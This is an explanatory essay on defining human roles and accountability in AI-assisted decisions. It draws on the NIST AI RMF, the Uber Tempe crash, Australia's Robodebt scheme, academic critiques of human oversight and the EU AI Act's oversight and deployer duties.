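# Defining Human Roles and Responsibilities in AI Decision-Making Systems

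## What the guidance asks organisations to define

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation reaches with the help of an AI system's output, such as a score, ranking, recommendation or draft. Banks use such systems to assess loans, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort job applications and public agencies to check claims. In each setting, people apply the output to individual cases, monitor whether the system works and answer for the results. Bodies that write guidance on AI governance ask organisations to settle in advance who these people are and what each of them may do.

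A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims for housing support a month. A model bought from a software company scores each claim from 0 to 100, and a high score means that the claim probably contains an error or a false statement. The 1,000 highest-scoring claims go to ten reviewers, 100 to each, and the agency pays the other 9,000 without review. One claimant gets a score of 82 because her employer reported two months' wages in a single month, so she appears to earn twice what she declared. The reviewer can pay the claim, ask for payslips or stop it, and he stops it. She misses her rent, and her payslips later prove that she had declared her income correctly.

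### Task, authority, accountability and liability

Being "responsible" for the mistake can mean several things. The reviewer did the task by opening the file and stopping the claim. Authority is the power to settle the matter, and he may have had only part of it. Suppose the agency's rules let a reviewer stop any claim alone but require a team leader's signature to pay one that scores above 80. If this claim scored above 80, the reviewer needed that signature to avoid the mistake.

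Accountability is the duty to explain a result to a minister, a board or the claimant, and to put it right. In the agency, it might rest with the director who put the model into use and who may never have seen this file. Liability is narrower and covers what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages or a fine. It will often fall on the agency as a legal body rather than on the people inside it, though this depends on the country and the statute.

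An organisation can assign tasks and authority by memo, but it cannot remove its legal liability that way. Assigning accountability on paper means little if the person has no power over what they answer for. A manager who blames the reviewer for wrongly stopped claims, while keeping the signature rule, has assigned accountability without giving the reviewer that power.

A *reviewer* decides or checks individual cases with the AI output in front of them. An *overseer* monitors how the system and its reviewers perform as a whole, and can restrict or stop the system's use. The *accountable owner* is the named senior person who answers for the system's use and results. The other parties are the affected person (here the claimant), the provider (the software company that supplied the model) and the deployer (the agency that uses it).

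### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, asks organisations to define such roles in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress mandated the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers every sector and every kind of AI system, so it contains no specific guidance on benefit claims or loans.

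NIST sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the policies, roles, training and culture of the whole organisation, and runs through the other functions.
- **Map** establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. It should leave the organisation able to make a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** covers the testing and tracking of the risks that mapping has found.
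- **Manage** covers what the organisation does about them.

Each function has categories and numbered subcategories, which describe outcomes but not how to achieve them. Several of these concern people. GOVERN 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, GOVERN 2.3 for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and MAP 3.5 for defined and documented human oversight processes.

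The framework is voluntary, as NIST repeats in the companion Roadmap, and organisations may apply some subcategories and leave out others. The benefits agency could ignore all of them without breaking any NIST rule, though it may have separate legal duties. NIST says that organisations need accountability mechanisms, clear roles and the right incentives, but that using the framework will not by itself produce them. In 2023 it published no evidence that organisations that follow the framework end up with more trustworthy systems, and it left that evaluation to future work.

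### Appendix C

The fullest treatment of human roles is in a two-page appendix on human-AI interaction. NIST opens it by warning that when a model's designers turn human circumstances into numbers, they have to leave out context that a decision-maker may need. This happened with the stopped claim. The model had the wage record, but nothing in its data showed that the employer had run two payrolls in one month.

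NIST then describes a range of human-AI configurations, meaning ways to divide a decision between a system and people, from fully autonomous to fully manual. In the appendix's three examples, the system makes the decision itself, defers to a human expert, or gives a human decision-maker an additional opinion.

The agency already uses two of these configurations with a single model. The system in effect decides the 9,000 low-scoring claims, since payment follows from the score and no person looks at the file. For the 1,000 high-scoring claims, the score is an additional opinion that the reviewer weighs against the documents. The agency could add deferral by having the model send a reviewer, without a score, any claim unlike those in its training data, such as one from a person with four part-time employers. An organisation therefore has to define the configuration for each kind of decision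 rather than for the system as a whole.

The human's job differs in each configuration. When the system decides alone, no one reviews its decisions, so an error stands unless an overseer catches it by sampling finished cases. When the system defers to an expert, the expert sees only the cases it hands over, so no one reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence. When the system provides an additional opinion, a person sees every case but may rely too heavily on its output. NIST names these configurations but does not explain how to choose among them, and other writers have proposed finer scales of automation for that purpose.

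NIST says that some systems may need no human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression, while others "may specifically require human oversight". The appendix gives no test for telling the two apart. The closest guidance is in an earlier passage on priorities, where NIST suggests giving more attention to systems whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly, or that were trained on sensitive personal data, and less to systems that deal only with other computers and non-sensitive data. NIST also cautions there that systems with no human users can still have later safety or social effects.

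The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has since written a more specific framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be rated riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the benefits model would rank as high-risk even if its statistics are basic, because a wrong score can lead to someone losing their home.

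The appendix sets all this within a list of four issues that "merit further consideration and research".

The first issue is the need to define and differentiate human roles, which covers the configurations and the compression example. The second is bias. People bring their own assumptions to every stage, from the design of a model to the final decision, and an opaque system can make the effect worse. NIST includes the organisation as a source of bias because its habits influence how it builds teams and who controls decisions. For example, if the managers who bought a model also draw up the role chart, their optimism about the model can influence how they assign roles.

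Another issue is that combining people and AI gives variable results. In some conditions the combination is more biased than either the person or the system alone, and NIST gives perceptual judgements as an example. In others, the two make up for each other's weaknesses and perform better together. A human reviewer therefore does not guarantee a better decision, and an organisation has to find out which result it is getting. The last issue is how to present information from the system, because people interpret the same output and explanation differently depending on their preferences, traits and skills.

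NIST presents these as open problems, and the appendix gives no procedure for solving them. The first issue is worded as a requirement, although it appears in a list of research questions. NIST was probably sure that organisations need distinct roles but unsure how best to define them. It also says that how far people have the power and incentive to challenge AI output needs further study, and suggests collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule deployed systems. The benefits agency could start collecting this data immediately by logging each case in which a reviewer pays a high-scoring claim, along with the reason.

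### GOVERN 3.2 and the separation of overseers from users

In subcategory GOVERN 3.2, NIST asks organisations to address the first issue. Their policies and procedures should "define and differentiate" the jobs people have within human-AI configurations and the jobs they have in overseeing AI systems. Differentiating the jobs is more demanding than defining them. The agency could clearly define a reviewer's job and an overseer's job and still give both to the same team leader, without separating the two jobs.

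NIST expands on each subcategory in the Playbook, an online companion of suggested actions that is also voluntary. For GOVERN 3.2, NIST says effective risk management includes clarifying the differences between people who oversee an AI system and people who use or interact with it. It suggests proficiency standards and training for both operating and overseeing the system. It also suggests procedures to track the risks of particular configurations, and asks organisations to document the appropriate level of human involvement in their decisions.

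NIST says little here about why the two groups should be separate. Its reasoning is clearer under GOVERN 2.1, which discusses testers and developers. Testers who are independent of developers, and who report through a risk function or directly to executives, may counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy. Their findings are also harder to bypass or ignore. In the framework itself, NIST applies similar reasoning to users, and calls it best practice to separate the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them.

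The agency example gives a further reason to separate the overseer's role from the reviewers'. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 high-scoring claims turn out to be sound in a normal month, and that a change in payroll reporting raises the figure to 360. Each of the ten reviewers, checking 100 claims, then sees about 36 mistaken flags a month instead of about 30. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of one reviewer's count is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so a rise of six could easily be chance. For the whole agency, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, and a rise of 60 is roughly four times that. An overseer with the pooled figures can see that something has gone wrong, but the reviewers probably can't tell from their own cases, however carefully they look. The overseer also has to judge the reviewers' decisions, which is awkward for someone who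 made them.

NIST's terms separate these roles less clearly, and an organisation that copies them directly may blur the roles again. In its list of people involved with AI systems, NIST groups operators, users who interpret output, auditors and management under "Operation and Monitoring". It reserves "Governance and Oversight" for senior leadership and boards, who are closer to the accountable owner than to anyone who watches error rates. NIST also uses "human-AI configuration" in two senses. In Appendix C the term covers the whole range from autonomous to manual, but in one of the Playbook's suggested actions it covers only AI systems treated as members of mainly human teams. The broader sense is more useful here because the agency needs to say who decides what even though the benefits model isn't a member of a team.

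The OCC's examiner framework distinguishes more plainly between who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use, and covers both under its heading for oversight.

### The revision

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice above the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST also reports there that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026. NIST says it will update the Playbook once the framework is done. Meanwhile, the agency is still building on version 1.0. Its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, includes an April 2026 announcement of a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure.

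The instruction matters here because GOVERN 3.2 belongs to GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The neighbouring subcategory, GOVERN 3.1, calls for diverse teams and is plainly covered by the order. GOVERN 3.2 mentions none of these subjects, so its content could be kept unchanged under a different heading and number, though this is a guess about an unpublished draft. An organisation that cites the subcategory in its own policies would do well to quote the wording and version along with the number.

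The framework's name may also change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a news report from autumn 2026, describes an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. The OCC's examiner framework already uses the new term, which the OCC says includes the technologies the old one covered. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, also uses the new term but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by that name.

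NIST also still has to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, among other matters, according to its bulletin on *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026). That report came out of a May 2026 workshop, attended by more than 400 people, on managing AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction.

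## What goes wrong when responsibility is unclear

Vague roles do little visible harm while an AI system works well, but once it starts making mistakes, people may fail to catch or correct them.

Sometimes everyone assumes that someone else is checking. Suppose the benefits agency asks a team leader to look over every claim that a reviewer wants to stop. Out of 100 sound claims that look suspicious, a careful reviewer working alone might clear 80 and wrongly stop 20. If the team leader is just as careful and works independently, she clears 16 of those 20, and only 4 claimants lose their money. But each knows that the other is also checking, and may take less care. If each clears only half of the sound claims they see, 25 claimants lose their money, compared with 20 when the reviewer worked alone. The real result could be worse, because both people read the same file and will tend to miss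 the same things.

Power and information can also end up with different people. The reviewer has read the file but has no power to pay the claim, and under the signature rule he can still take the blame for it. The director has the power to withdraw the model but may see only a monthly count of stopped claims. Wrongly stopped claims raise that count, so the model's mistakes look like savings to her.

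Even a fault that everyone knows about can persist if nobody has the job of fixing it. The overseer may spot the 60 extra mistaken flags a month that follow the change in payroll reporting, but the software company may blame the agency's data while the agency's data team blames the model. After eight months, the model would have flagged 480 more valid claims than usual.

Official investigators found versions of these failures in a fatal crash in the United States and a welfare scheme in Australia.

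### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame or legal liability.

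The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it never correctly predicted her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact.

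Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

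Several of Uber's decisions had left her as the last safeguard. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched these off in automated mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Until autumn 2017, Uber also put a second employee in each car to log unusual events. It then had one person monitor the car and log events on a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars.

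Uber's supervisors could have checked what operators were doing, because each car had a driver-facing camera, but they told investigators that they rarely reviewed the footage. Spot checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, and the company relied partly on operators to report one another. Once operators drove alone, no colleague was in the car to report them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. Yet Uber knew that operators broke the rule against phones. Its reviews had caught 18 of them in less than a year, and it had dismissed nine.

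Nobody at Uber's test division worked full-time on safety risk. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the person running the test programme also had to judge whether changes to it were safe. The company had no document setting out which departments and staff were responsible for assessing risk. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the factors contributing to the crash.

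The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on criminal charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons, and sent the case back for further review. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety practices. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

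The backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while a show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

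### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its rule-based system compared two income figures and applied a fixed formula to the difference. It did not use machine learning, but the confusion over who was checking what could have arisen with either technology.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces much of the overview from the Commission's final report, describes the older process. DHS had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still didn't match,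 required the employer to report what it had paid and when.

Robodebt's designers removed most of that work. They planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. The recipient now had to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the reported income evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

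In a hypothetical case, a recipient earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, and the system divides it by 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $500 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. The law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she owes nothing. Under the old process, a compliance officer could have found this out by asking her employer for her dates of work.

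DHS had in effect given the officers' job to the recipients, who had less power and less information than anyone else involved. The checks went back about five years, although the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It did not explain in the debt notices how it had calculated the debts, and it added a 10% penalty to the debts without evidence that the recipient had done anything wrong.

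Officials knew about Robodebt's central flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, raised concerns that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015, DHS sent two ministers a document reporting DSS's view that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. Within two weeks, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. In it, they wrote that no legislation was required and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet could have stopped Robodebt, but it approved the scheme based on a proposal that left out the strongest reason to reject it.

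Later warnings also failed to stop it. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have predicted that it would average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, examined the scheme, DSS supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. It handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that public servants told the Commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the service.

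Recipients also won appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The Commission recommended that both departments have a system for telling senior officials about significant tribunal decisions. Without such a system, an appeal can correct a single debt without changing the method that produced it.

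*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely by income averaging. The government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers an explanation of why blame so often settles on one person after an automated system fails. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

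Elish argues that engineers, managers and software share control of an automated system, but courts and the public still look for an individual who was in charge at the moment of failure, and the operator is the easiest person to find. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. In both cases, Elish argues, public accounts focused on human error and paid less attention to the design that had made those errors more likely.

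Vasquez only partly fits the idea. Elish's term is for people who had little control over the failure, and the NTSB found that Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But she had no control over the disabled brakes, the loss of the second operator or the supervisors' neglect of the video. She was at fault, but she took more of the blame than her share of the control justified. In Robodebt, the blame fell outside the organisation, on recipients who had to pay a penalty for debts that many of them did not owe.

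Elish draws on a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often this happens. But it does suggest a way to check any role chart: for each person on it, the organisation can ask what they would be blamed for and whether they could have prevented it. Under the signature rule, the benefits agency's reviewer would be blamed for mistakes they couldn't have prevented.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

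Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, doubts that giving the operator more authority would be enough. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others insist that staff keep their discretion or that human involvement be meaningful. Green finds that nearly all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the required oversight.

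Evidence suggests that human overseers often can't catch an automated system's errors. People tend to follow automated advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), and when they do override it, they often override the wrong cases. If so, requiring human oversight leaves most of the harm in place. It also makes the system easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the human as a safeguard, and easier to defend after an error, because the agency and the vendor can blame that person for not catching it.

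Arizona's rules for test cars similarly required companies to file a statement of compliance only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to file one because its cars carried an operator. Having an operator thus reduced the scrutiny Uber faced, although the NTSB concluded from its review of the research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

The benefits agency could write in its policy that a human reviews every flagged claim. The wording would be the same whether the reviewers wrongly stopped 30 or 200 of the 300 sound claims that the model flags in a normal month.

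Green therefore wants to move the burden of justification from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would need evidence that people can provide that oversight. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits agency, for example, might test reviewers on claims with known answers and abandon the plan if they can't tell correct flags from mistaken ones.

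Robodebt gives some support to this proposal but also exposes a weakness in it. The scheme passed an institutional check when Cabinet approved it, but the check failed because officials had withheld the information that mattered. Public review might have worked better, because anyone who knew the law and saw the averaging formula could have spotted the conflict, as the DSS lawyers did. Broadly in line with Green's proposal, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments make their algorithms and business rules available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions.

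The Robodebt case is also a reason not to read Green as an argument for removing people. The Commission concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The compliance officers in the old process had time, legal powers and evidence beyond the system's own figures, whereas Vasquez had to watch a system that seldom failed and react within seconds when it did. These jobs are so different that people's failure at one is little evidence that they would fail at the other.

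### The case for keeping human roles

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II accept much of Green's criticism but develop a fuller defence of human roles. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weakness, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. But a person and a machine working together form a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone.

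They disagree with Green mainly about what the person is there to do. Much of his evidence concerns whether people correct a system's errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a human may have other purposes, such as keeping a service running when the machine breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, slowing a process that would otherwise move too fast, or treating the affected person with dignity. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the model could still be worth having if she listens to the claimant and explains the decision. Lawmakers should therefore decide which of these roles they want and regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it.

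This is a good reply to anyone who would drop human review because it doesn't improve accuracy, but it is a weaker reply to Green's worry about legitimacy and may even make that problem worse. An agency whose reviewers fail to catch errors could say they are there for dignity. Requiring the agency to name the purpose in advance and show evidence suited to it would prevent this, and would restore Green's burden of justification. The evidence for error correction is an error rate, while for dignity the agency could ask claimants whether anyone listened to them. It could also count how often what claimants said changed the result, since they gain little from talking to someone who has no power to change anything.

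### What a written role can fix

Neither case suggests that a clearer job description for the person nearest the system would have been enough. Vasquez's role was already clear. Uber banned phones and trained her to keep her hands near the wheel, and the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". But Uber had not defined the work of the people above her, such as who had to review the video and how often, or who could object on safety grounds to removing the second operator.

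Written roles work well for gaps of that kind. The benefits agency could require the overseer to investigate whenever reviewers find more than 345 mistaken flags in a month, which is about three standard deviations above the normal 300. It could also let the overseer suspend the scores for the affected claims unless the director refuses in writing. Then nobody could assume that the software company was dealing with the payroll problem, and if the director chose to carry on, there would be a record of who decided and what they knew. But the overseer would need staff to investigate, and the reviewers would need enough time on each file to find the mistaken flags.

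When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made such changes alongside its new roles. It set up an independent safety department, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, which would help even if the driver was inattentive. The NTSB judged that the changes to oversight began to address the deficiencies.

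Defining roles in writing helps much less when people choose not to pass on the relevant information. Services Australia, which now does the work of DHS, reports that the government accepted 56 of the Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, welfare law scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

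Two of the Commission's recommendations show how much the form of a duty matters. One would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, but the 2015 proposal already contained such a statement, and it was false. The other would require officials to attach the legal advice, so that ministers can read the lawyers' warning themselves.

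## Roles that the law already assigns

The law assigns some responsibilities before an organisation defines any roles of its own. These duties usually fall on the organisation rather than a person, so it can choose an employee or pay a contractor to carry them out. If nobody does, a court or regulator will still hold the organisation responsible.

To find these duties, the benefits agency could start from a single decision, such as stopping a claim. Which laws apply depends on where the claimants live and what kind of body is deciding. Each law assigns the agency a role and has its own term for it, so the agency may be a "deployer" under one law and a "controller" under another. For each role, the agency can list its legal duties, when each one begins, and which employee will carry it out.

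The agency would still have a deployer's duties if the software company ran the model on its own computers. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", as quoted by VDE, a German technology association. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) covers the European Commission's guidelines on a different part of the Act, its transparency rules. In those guidelines, the Commission looks at who takes responsibility for deploying the system and for how people use it, and does not require a deployer to have technical control. An agency that built its own model would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

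### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties about human roles concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I), or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). That list includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about essential public benefits.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a human reviewer would not take the agency's model out of this category, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the list. The Act requires human involvement once a system is high-risk.

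One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the benefits model. A system searches benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud, and a human case handler assesses each one it flags. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because the flag determines whose application faces more scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The same reasoning applies to the claimant who scored 82. The reviewer stopped her claim, but without the flag he would never have seen it and the agency would have paid it.

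A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. How people use the system can help to show that it poses no significant risk, but adding a human to the process isn't enough by itself. The provider can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, and the benefits model probably does this.

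In the Commission's two chatbot examples, a case handler consults a chatbot and then grants or refuses a benefit. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt. One that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision.

If adding a reviewer could remove the label, an agency could avoid the rules with even the weakest form of review. Arizona's rules for test cars had this defect, since Uber avoided a filing requirement by putting an operator in the car. An agency with excellent reviewers may still find it unfair to carry the same label as one whose reviewers approve everything, but the AI Act lets an organisation take account of context later, when it decides how much oversight a high-risk system needs.

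All of this is still a draft. The European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July 2026 as the last day for comments. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final guidelines will only be the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with it.

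### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 concerns the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, under which the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

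- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

For the benefits model, the software company would have to warn the agency that two payrolls in one month can look like a doubled wage. It would also have to give reviewers a way to set a score aside and give someone a way to stop the scoring.

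Article 14 imposes a fairly weak duty on automation bias. The provider has to enable people to stay aware of the bias, but there is no limit on how often they may give in to it. An on-screen warning might therefore satisfy the wording even if it doesn't change any decisions.

Article 14 uses "human oversight" for two jobs that an organisation should keep separate. A reviewer overrides the output in a particular situation. An overseer does most of the monitoring for unexpected performance and is usually the one who stops the system. Both need to interpret output and know about automation bias, although the reviewer interprets one score and the overseer interprets a month of scores. The Act does not distinguish between these roles and refers only to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

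An agency could therefore list its ten reviewers under "human oversight" on its chart and believe it had covered the whole article. Those reviewers could override scores all month and still miss a rise in mistaken flags that shows only in the pooled figures. The text does not require one person to have all five abilities. The safer reading is that the agency may divide them as long as someone has each one, and its chart should name the reviewer or the overseer beside each ability.

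Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception removes the second check for some of the people who most need it, because a false match in these areas can do great harm.

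The word "separately" matters here, because a second person who merely signs off the first one's conclusion has not verified the match separately.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates the July amendment, but Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text with this sentence unchanged. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources, so the Act doesn't dictate job titles or staff numbers.

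The agency's signature rule shows how a deployer could fail to meet Article 26 even with well-designed software. The reviewer can set aside a score of 82 on his screen, so the software company has met its own duty. But he can't pay the claim without the team leader's signature. If the agency has appointed him for this part of the oversight, he arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The agency could appoint the team leader instead, but she would need training to interpret the score and enough time to read the files, which "support" presumably includes.

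IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it fulfils this duty. A chart can show that the agency appointed someone, but the agency would need other records to show that the person was competent or could change a decision.

The July amendment loosened a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning a general understanding of AI among staff. Providers and deployers must take measures to support it but, as Legal 500 explains, they don't have to guarantee any specific level. The agency shouldn't confuse this duty with Article 26, because a general course on AI could count towards literacy and still leave a reviewer unable to interpret a score on a housing claim.

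The article also gives deployers duties that no individual reviewer could perform. In the May 2026 text on the European Commission page, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

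If the extra mistaken flags after the payroll change created a risk of that kind, the benefits agency couldn't keep running the model while the software company and the data team blamed each other. The overseer's role should include the power to suspend the scores.

Other duties fall to staff who may never see a claim. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs, so someone in IT has to set the retention period. A public authority may not use a system that isn't in the EU's database, so whoever buys its software has to check that the system is listed. Staff who write to claimants need to tell them that the agency uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

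### When the AI Act duties begin

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. But the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so an organisation that waits for the standards could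 run out of time.

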